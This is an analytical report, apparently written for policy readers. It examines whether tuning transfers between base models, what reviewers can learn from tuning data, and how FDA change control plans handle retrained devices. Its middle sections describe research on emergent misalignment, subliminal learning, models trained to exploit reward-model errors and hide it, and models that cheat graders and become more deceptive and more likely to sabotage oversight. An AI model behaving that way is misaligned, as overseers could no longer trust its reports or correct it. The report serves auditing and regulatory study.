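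Narrower tuning, such as training for one language, can also transfer. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues trained the tuned Llama 3.0 further on about 16,700 Turkish examples, then added the resulting change in its weights to the tuned Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, matching Llama 3.0's score after the Turkish training. The same procedure did not improve performance in Sinhala, because the tuned Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than Llama 3.0 was after its extra training.

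### How closely related the models have to be

Cao and colleagues require the two base models to have the same number of layers, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Models that meet these conditions can use the same tuning file, but it may not have the same effect on both.

The clearest demonstration uses five snapshots of one base model, OLMo 2 7B, saved at different points in a single pretraining run and sharing the same architecture and tokenizer. Three came from the long first stage on general web text and two from a short second stage on higher-quality and specialist text. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting weight changes to the other snapshots. Adding the fourth snapshot's changes raised the fifth's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly above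 the 75.5% it reached with its own fine-tuning. Adding the second snapshot's changes instead lowered the fifth's score from 65.5% to 17.3%.

The team argues that transfer works best when the two models lie in a linearly connected region, meaning that blending their parameters in any proportion gives a model that performs about as well as they do. The starting model's ability also seems to matter, since the early snapshots gained little from any transferred difference. Further fine-tuning repaired the damage, raising the worst-affected model from 17.3% to 78.7%, but a developer who does this is no longer just reusing the old tuning.

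Tuning may also fail to transfer between base models trained separately from different random starting values, because the internal units of a neural network have no fixed order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the connections into and out of them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two models may therefore learn similar features but store them in different positions, so that a weight difference taken from one adjusts the wrong units in the other.

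Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, try to correct for this by reordering. Their method first pairs up the attention heads of the two models (parallel components that each draw on different parts of the input), using a measure that ignores the order of units inside a head. It then matches the units within each pair, reorders the weight difference accordingly and adds it to the new model. In tests on image and text tasks, they report transferring specialist fine-tuning to new base models without any training or data. Finding the best ordering exactly is impractical, so the method uses an approximate one. It also assumes that the second model has a counterpart for each unit of the first, which would not be true of a wider model or one that had learned different features.

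Base models can also differ in how they generate text. Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several passes, in a flexible order, instead of writing from left to right. Developers often make them by training an ordinary language model further, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) took the weight changes from tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, and added them to Dream-7B, a diffusion model converted from the same base. They scaled the changes by a factor chosen on one benchmark. Dream's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 20.8% to 40.2%, slightly higher than the 38.4% scored by Dream's own tuned version.

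Results on other models were uneven. Another diffusion model, DreamReasoner, improved from 5.8% to 21.2% on a hard mathematics competition after receiving tuning transferred from Qwen3-8B, but its own tuned version scored 71.7%. A third model, DiffuCoder, got slightly worse on two of three programming tests.

The transfer also worked in only one direction. When Qin and colleagues added the diffusion model's tuning difference to the ordinary base, the GSM8K score fell from 62.5% to 56.0%. They suggest that the diffusion model keeps most of the structure that the ordinary tuning relied on, whereas tuning done after the conversion may rely on features the original base lacks. If so, tuning is more likely to transfer from a base model to models derived from it than in the reverse direction, though Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues got good results moving Llama 3.1's tuning difference back to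 Llama 3.0.

Weight differences from continued pretraining did not transfer well. Qin and colleagues tried differences taken from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics and code, and these were 70 to 82 times larger than the differences from tuning. A developer who instils values late in pretraining, as in some of the experiments described earlier, may therefore be unable to transfer those values by copying weight differences.

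### Refusals and other values

Almost all the evidence so far concerns skills such as mathematics and programming, which researchers test first because a computer can check the answers. A regulator would care more about whether a model with transferred tuning still refuses to help with a crime.

*Chat Vector* (2023), an early study of the method, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 in Traditional Chinese and then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat version and the original base. In the paper's case studies, the resulting model declined a harmful prompt, while a version fine-tuned without the added difference suggested illegal methods. A model that began as Meta's chat version and then went through the same pretraining and fine-tuning also suggested illegal methods, apparently because the further training had weakened its refusals. For a developer updating a model, adding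 the safety tuning last therefore looks better than relying on it to last through further training, though the evidence is a few examples and doesn't include a refusal rate.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) tested a "safety vector", which its method extracts from one model's internal activity and uses to edit the weights. The team swapped vectors between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both models improved on safety benchmarks without a significant loss of usefulness, and the smaller one gained more from the larger model's vector than from its own. The swap requires two models with the same internal width, which no two models in the team's original selection had. Their developer had also already tuned both Qwen models, so the vector may have strengthened existing refusals, which is easier than creating them in a base model that has none.

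Other methods adjust the safety component to each model that receives it. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter for models with compatible architectures, but its strength is recalibrated layer by layer for every recipient. *EnchTable* (2025) extracts a general-purpose safety vector and scales it during merging to limit the damage to the recipient's other skills. Both methods are mainly meant to restore safety to models fine-tuned for another task, which is an easier test than transfer to a new base model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) examines in more detail which weights are responsible for refusals, but it transplants them between a tuned model and its own untuned counterpart, so both models share the same base.

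The effect of transferred tuning depends heavily on how strongly it is applied. In *AR-MAP*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary language models with DPO and added the resulting weight differences to diffusion models from the same bases. They tested the results on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions and so comes closer to measuring a value than a mathematics test does. On the diffusion model SDAR-8B, adding the differences at their original size raised the score from 48.3 to 50.1. Tripling them raised it to 55.8, about the same as the best method of training the diffusion model directly. For mathematics, the best multiplier was two, and at three the GSM8K score fell from 90.8 to 60.4. A regulator's approval of the file of weight differences would not cover any particular multiplier, although most of the gain in truthfulness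 came from increasing the multiplier.

These studies make it plausible that refusals transfer between closely related models much as skills do. They don't show that the recipient refuses the same requests as the original, since a safety score can rise while the model becomes more lenient on one subject and stricter on another. Refusals may also be fragile, because rounding the parameters of Perplexity's retuned 70-billion-parameter model brought back censorship that the tuning had removed, and changing the base alters the parameters far more than rounding does. This work provides almost no evidence about whether subtler traits, such as a willingness to deceive, transfer.

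### One reward model, two characters

A reward model scores finished text, so its dimensions don't have to match those of the model it trains. It therefore seems well suited to reuse, since a developer could keep one approved reward model and use it to train each new base model.

Preference training only shifts the odds a model starts with. If the reward model scores a candid answer one point higher than an evasive one and β is 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the candid answer over the evasive one by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.39.

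- A model that starts out giving the candid answer 50% of the time has odds of 1. They rise to 7.39, which is 88%.
- A model that starts at 5% has odds of 0.053. They rise to 0.39, which is 28%.

Tuning with the same reward model and settings has produced one assistant that is candid nearly 90% of the time and another that is evasive nearly 75% of the time.

The developer could bring the second model up to 88% by widening the reward gap to about 2.5 points or lowering β to about 0.2. Widening the gap requires changing the reward model, and lowering β loosens the penalty on every other question, including those where the scores are unreliable.

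The change of base can also be expressed in points of reward. In this example, replacing the first starting model with the second has the same effect as keeping the first and changing the candid answer's lead from 1 point to −0.47, which would reward evasion over candor. Christian and colleagues use the same idea to compare real models, treating the difference between any two as an implied reward. Across all 21 pairings of tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models below 405 billion parameters, they found the same split between "freedom" and "love" that they had found in reward models. The gap generally widened as the models grew, so larger models may not solve this problem.

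A developer can narrow the gap between the two base models in advance by fine-tuning both on many candid answers, but this helps only on the subjects those answers cover.

The calculation assumes that the reward model can judge both models' answers equally well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *RewardBench 2*. They used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO, and measured the results on nine tasks. Reward models from the same lineage as Tulu worked about equally well, even though their benchmark scores varied widely. Reward models from a different starting point gave much worse results, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. Some of these mismatched reward models were still closely related to Tulu, since they came from Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which descends from the same Llama base.

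Reward models were easier to reuse for choosing the best of 16 answers that a language model had already written. Their benchmark scores predicted their results on this task well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Selection doesn't change the language model's parameters, so the model can't learn to exploit errors in the scores.

For training, Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe behind a good reward model rather than the model itself, which means training a new reward model from the right lineage on the old preference data. This is sensible engineering, but it is awkward for a regulator who approved the old scores, because Christian and colleagues found that the same data can produce different scores on another base. DPO has the same problem, since its ideal solution also depends on the starting model.

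### When the same data teach only one model

Developers can use the same text files of examples or preferences to tune any base model, but the files may not teach every model the same thing. The most striking evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on them without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers cats.

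Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. They argued mathematically that when both start from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This doesn't happen reliably when the student starts from different parameters.

Later experiments found that a trait can also pass between different base models, but more weakly than between copies of the same one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences written by a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B to fine-tune both a fresh copy of that model and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the adapter settings, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one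 run, but a smaller version with two runs per student showed the same gap.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked out which shared properties matter. They used small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, for which they could vary the random starting values and the order of the pretraining data separately. They counted a student as affected only if it preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers did. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

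| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median gain among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

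None of the shared properties was strictly necessary, but without a common base the effect was typically small, though the largest gain between models that differed in both respects was 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after very long training that also damaged the student model's language ability, so they may not reflect what happens in commercial tuning.

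One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and that part of this direction is specific to each model. That part slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internals can best predict the numbers by moving in the same direction, but for a different model the numbers are closer to noise.

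Even a shared base model doesn't guarantee the effect. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters, and they conclude that it is a fragile by-product of training with adapters. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full fine-tuning of a small model, so whether it depends on adapters is in dispute.

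The effect also depends less on a shared base model when the data carry more meaning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one earlier study in which hidden influence crossed model families through ordinary prose, and another in which prose carried it to a different model more readily than numbers did. Tang and colleagues tried a form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Much of that signal came from the probabilities of the animal words themselves, which any student with a compatible tokenizer can use, regardless of its internals.

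Ordinary tuning data are more like prose than lists of numbers. A thousand clear examples of declining to diagnose a rash should teach most competent base models to decline. Problems arise in situations the examples don't cover. In such situations, Tice and colleagues' identically tuned models still differed by up to 25 percentage points in how often they chose misaligned actions.

### Which objects a developer can carry over

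The written specification and the data are text, so they are the easiest files to move to a new base model. Example data will probably also have a similar effect on the new base in the subjects they cover well. Preference data and reward models are less dependable, because preference training shifts a model from a starting point that depends on the base. A weight difference or an adapter can transfer a whole tuning with almost no computation, but only to a base with matching dimensions and a compatible tokenizer, and it works reliably only when that base is closely related to the original.

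The second premise is therefore true only in a narrower form than the argument for separate review needs. A developer moving from one release of a base model to the next can often keep most of the tuning's effect on skills, and perhaps on refusals. A developer switching to another company's model can keep the tuning files but has to establish their effect again. This is a reason for regulators to tie any approval to a list of base models on which the tuning has been tested.

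A looser rule, such as letting an approval cover every base model of the same family and architecture, would be simpler to administer, but the OLMo snapshots would have satisfied it, including the pair in which a transferred weight difference lowered the mathematics score from 65.5% to 17.3%. A developer would notice a drop that large in the first hour of testing, but might miss a similar failure in how a model handles a suicidal user unless they reran the tests written for that situation on the new combination of base model and tuning.

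## What a reviewer can learn from the tuning materials

The case for separate review assumes that a reviewer can judge from the tuning materials how the finished model will behave. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by training a model to misbehave in a known way and then checking whether anyone could have predicted or found the fault. They have produced a good deal of evidence about training data and about comparing two models, less about rewards, and very little about written specifications.

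A reviewer can learn from a specification what the developer wanted, and a tester needs it to judge whether a refusal is a fault or a policy. But it isn't evidence of what the training achieved. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update. Most downstream models come with even less information. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in the documentation of about three-quarters of the 500 models they studied, but these often held only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how the model had been tested.

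### Training data with unexpectedly broad effects

Example data don't always show how a tuned model will behave, though they look more promising because the model learns from them directly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

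Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the user hadn't asked for it. A reviewer who read only the answers could not have distinguished the second control from the harmful dataset.

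In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by tuning models on bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Tuning on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment whatever the subject, while tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model tuned on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, though they are harder for a reviewer to spot by reading. The effect can also be large in small models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining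 99% coherent.

A competent reviewer would reject most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, even without knowing about that effect, because insecure code and bad medical advice are faults in themselves. Data that look acceptable are harder to judge. Training a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model by training on plain lists of numbers the other model generated.

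Features of the data that a reader would ignore also matter. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of three datasets but kept the content, rewriting bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell for every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined an apparent cure, in which a handful of well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, and found that most of the effect came from a difference in answer length. It concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. This suggests that emergent misalignment may be less common in ordinary tuning, but it also makes it harder to predict from the data.

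A reviewer who also has the base model can make better predictions. For each of 822 test questions, Li and colleagues measured how far the untuned model's internal activity on that question lay from its average activity on the tuning data. The tuned model tended to give worse answers to questions that were closer to the tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 pairings of model and dataset. Li and colleagues reported the best-performing layer of each network, so a reviewer who doesn't know in advance which layer to use should expect a somewhat weaker correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. The method ranks questions within a given pairing but doesn't predict how misaligned the model will be overall.

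Still, a ranking of questions is useful, because standard tests can miss the questions that draw misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when most of the data was insecure code. When the instructions resembled the coding tasks in the data, the rates reached 25.0% and 43.3%. The control data, in which users asked for insecure code, also caused more misalignment than had first appeared. GPT-4.1 tuned on those data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing, although GPT-4o hardly did so at all.

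I think this is good evidence for showing a model's tuning data to its testers, but not for approving the model by reading that data.

A tester who knows that the tuning data are full of coding tasks or fish recipes can put the standard questions into those settings instead of guessing which settings to use.

### Rewards and graders

A reviewer who has a reward model can run it on any answer, as Christian and colleagues did when they scored every word in the vocabulary. There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the reviewer learns only about the ones someone thinks to try.

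Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. Another model graded its answers, following a written prompt to reward inaccurate ones. The model being trained received only a numerical score for each answer, which carries far less information than an example to imitate, but it still became broadly misaligned. The misalignment was considerably stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. A reviewer who read the grader's prompt would have objected to it, but could not have predicted from it how far the misalignment would spread, because that depended on the starting model.

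A grader that looks sound can still train bad behavior into a model. In a preliminary study, the same team found that models that learned to cheat on real programming problems also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to find the loophole in the grader before the model learned to exploit it.

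### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether reviewers could find a model's hidden objective. They taught a model 52 invented claims about errors in reward models, such as that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, and trained it to exploit these supposed errors and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

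This is the best evidence in favour of the third premise, though it comes from only four teams and one model. The data were also unusually informative, because Marks and colleagues had taught the model its 52 claims through documents that described them in plain words, which a team could find by searching. Example conversations and preference pairs seldom describe what they teach.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise in which the auditor had no training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and gave an AI agent tools for finding the behaviour. The agent made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, and raised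 the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools.

The tools' success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned it from descriptive documents. It helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. Ordinary tuning relies heavily on example conversations, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for a regulator.

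### Reading the difference between two models

A reviewer who has the base model and the weight difference can run the base and tuned models on the same text and compare their internal activity, since nobody can read the weight difference directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the tuning. They averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens, then translated it into words by finding the tokens it most resembled and by adding an enlarged copy of it to the tuned model's activity while the model wrote. With the enlarged difference added, a model tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

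The team gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them when allowed five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with the clues earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

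The limits the team reports matter more for regulation than the 91%. The traces appear to come from overfitting to very uniform data, and they weaken sharply when the data are more varied. Ordinary chat tuning left few traces or none. The method therefore works best on small, single-purpose modifications and worst on the broad tuning that gives a general assistant its character.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler comparison that works better on varied data. It needs only the scores each model assigns to possible next tokens, and it counts which tokens the tuning most often pushes up. They tried it on an openly available copy of the hidden-objective model. Without any targeted questions, it turned up words connected with at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. A claim about Spanish answers appeared only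 when they used Spanish or multilingual text. The team already had the list of claims, which makes it much easier to see why a word like "decimal" matters. A reviewer without the list could use the word only as a starting point for further investigation.

Other tools are meant to identify the internal features that tuning changed. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into many features. People can try to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature, associated with toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the tuning data was bad, before their behavioural test showed anything wrong. They note that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew the fault, had questions that brought it out, and were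 comparing models before and after brief, narrow tuning.

Work from 2026 has improved these tools without removing the difficulty. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) isolated internal directions that cause the tuned behaviour in ten test models, but these too had undergone narrow fine-tuning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that some apparent differences between models come partly from the comparison tool, and another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a continuing challenge. Reviewers may not need to examine a model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed, and this approach performed about as well as a method based on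 sparse autoencoders.

### Paired testing

A reviewer can use the starting model most directly by running the same tests on it and the tuned model. Hacker and Holweg propose this comparison for tracing a fault to one company or the other.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide a careful version called EMERGE. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and it leaves out items on the same subject as the tuning data. For each kind of behaviour, it calculates

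shift = (rate after tuning − rate before tuning) / (1 − rate before tuning)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Dividing the increase in misbehaviour by the largest increase possible lets reviewers compare behaviours that started at different rates. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, the team also tuned a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no shift, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning itself explains the results.

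Suppose a company tunes an assistant on clinical conversations. Testers then run 1,000 conversations in which a patient mentions a symptom that needs urgent care. The original model misses it in 50 and the tuned model in 240. The shift is (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 0.20. A control model, tuned on the same questions but with answers that doctors have checked, misses it in 69, a shift of 0.02. Tuning on the checked answers therefore adds 19 misses, while tuning on the company's answers adds 190. The difference of 171 probably comes from the answers the company used.

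The totals don't show everything that changed. If the tuned model now handles 30 of the 50 conversations that the original got wrong, it must have 220 new failures, and those are the ones to investigate. Because answers vary from one run to the next, testers should repeat each conversation several times before treating a change in its result as real. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

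A single overall score for "misalignment" would lose even more information. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tuned, tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced an average score of zero on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study, but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

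### Faults that belong to the combination

Paired testing shows how a particular tuning changed a particular model, but it doesn't prove that the tuning is defective. Suppose the clinical company tunes two assistants on the same data and measures how often each gives dangerous advice.

| Starting model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2% | 3% |
| Assistant B | 2% | 22% |

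Someone who tests only B will blame the tuning for the 20-point rise. The company can reply that the same data added one point to A, and B's developer can reply that its model was as safe as A before tuning. Both are right, and 19 of the 20 points arise only when this data is used to tune B.

Real models differ by at least this much. Domingues and colleagues tuned all eight of their models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen's small shift may have more to do with its unusual architecture, which kept the adapter out of part of the network, than with a stronger tendency to behave well. They also trained each model on each dataset only once. But whether an adapter can reach all of a network depends on the combination of the two, and a reviewer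 could not learn this from reading the dataset.

Tuning may also worsen a fault that the starting model already had. Wang and colleagues found that an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow ways that included suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. A paired test would correctly show that the problem grew during tuning, but a reviewer would have found nothing to remove from the tuning data.

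Investigators can distinguish between the possibilities by applying the suspect tuning to a second base model and a harmless tuning to the first. This requires extra training runs, the original data and a copy of the starting model. The comparison can show that a fault comes from the combination, but it can't divide the 19 points between two companies whose products each passed their own tests. Only a test of the combined model would have found them before release.

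## Medical devices: approving changes before they are made

Medical device regulators have dealt with retrained models for years, because many diagnostic programs improve when their makers add data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the finished device, and since the end of 2022 US law has expressly allowed the same approval to cover a procedure for changing the device later. For a tuned medical model, that procedure would cover much of what advocates of separate review want regulators to see, including the data rules, the training method and the tests.

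### When a software change needs a new application

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A device with no predicate can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

Once a 510(k) device is on sale, its maker must file a new 510(k) before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or any major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader, generally covering any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

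The manufacturer applies this test itself. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks it into four questions.

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer probably needs no new 510(k) and records its reasoning.
2. Does the change only restore the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is usually enough.
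3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the intended use? If so, it probably needs one too.

Retraining a language model will often require a new application under this test. Improvements count as significant effects, so a manufacturer that retrains a model to produce much better clinical outcomes probably has to file. The rule also depends on what a change could do, so a manufacturer whose risk assessment finds a possible significant effect must file even if every test goes well.

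The FDA also considers software failures systematic, so their probability can't be estimated with traditional statistics. Where the overall probability of harm can't be estimated either, the agency tells manufacturers to judge the risk by severity alone. A chatbot that advises patients when to call an ambulance would then be judged by the worst outcome, death, however rarely it happens.

The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of urgent symptoms when the FDA clears it, and three rounds of retuning raise the figure to 5.8%, 6.6% and 7.4%. Each round adds less than one percentage point, but the final version misses nearly 50% more urgent symptoms than the cleared one. A manufacturer that compared each version only with the one before it might never file for a new clearance.

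### The three parts of a change plan

A company that retrains its model every quarter could therefore face four applications a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress authorised it in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. Section 515C, which the Act added to the main US statute on food, drugs and devices, lets a manufacturer make a change without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

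A predetermined change control plan is optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The statute is binding, but the FDA's recommendations on what to include in a plan are not. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out those recommendations, and the current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends that it include only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every user will get the same version.

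The modification protocol has four components, which set out for each change how the manufacturer will collect and manage data, which parts of the model it will retrain and how, what tests the new version must pass, and how the manufacturer will release the update, inform users and monitor the results. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version fails a test for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

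In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests in the protocol control the risks.

### An intensive care alarm

One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical intensive care program that analyses signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original program catches 90% of real episodes and that the plan lets that rate fall by no more than three percentage points.

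The description of modifications would cover retraining on more data of the same kind. In it, the manufacturer would promise a significantly lower false alarm rate and a sensitivity (the share of real episodes caught) within three points of the original.

The protocol would specify where the new recordings come from, how experts decide whether each one shows a real episode, and how to test the result. Suppose the test recordings contain 1,000 episodes. The original program catches 900 and the retrained one catches 895, because it picks up 25 that the original missed but misses 30 that the original caught. The estimated loss in sensitivity is half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one. The largest loss in that range is within the three-point limit, so the new version passes on sensitivity. With only 200 episodes and the same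 proportions, the interval would extend to a loss of nearly four points, and the new version would fail.

The FDA's example doesn't include an impact assessment, but its recommendations make the likely contents clear. The benefit is that nurses who hear fewer false alarms can give more attention to real ones. The main risk is that the program misses deteriorating patients, perhaps more often in groups with few recordings in the new data. The sensitivity limit controls the overall risk, and separate results for each patient group would show whether the program had become worse for any of them.

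If the retrained program passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change and releases it without a new application. In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained program turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer then needs a new application, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions.

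At least one company has updated a diagnostic model this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The FDA had authorised a plan for updates along with the original device. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly rules out), and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular subgroups.

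### Changes outside the plan

The FDA's other examples show how narrow a plan is. A company whose program analyses photographs of skin lesions can extend it to new smartphones if the plan covers phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The company can't use the plan to add a thermal camera, or to turn a tool for doctors into one for patients. A plan also can't add detection of collapsed lungs to a program that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, even if the program is equally accurate at both. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement".

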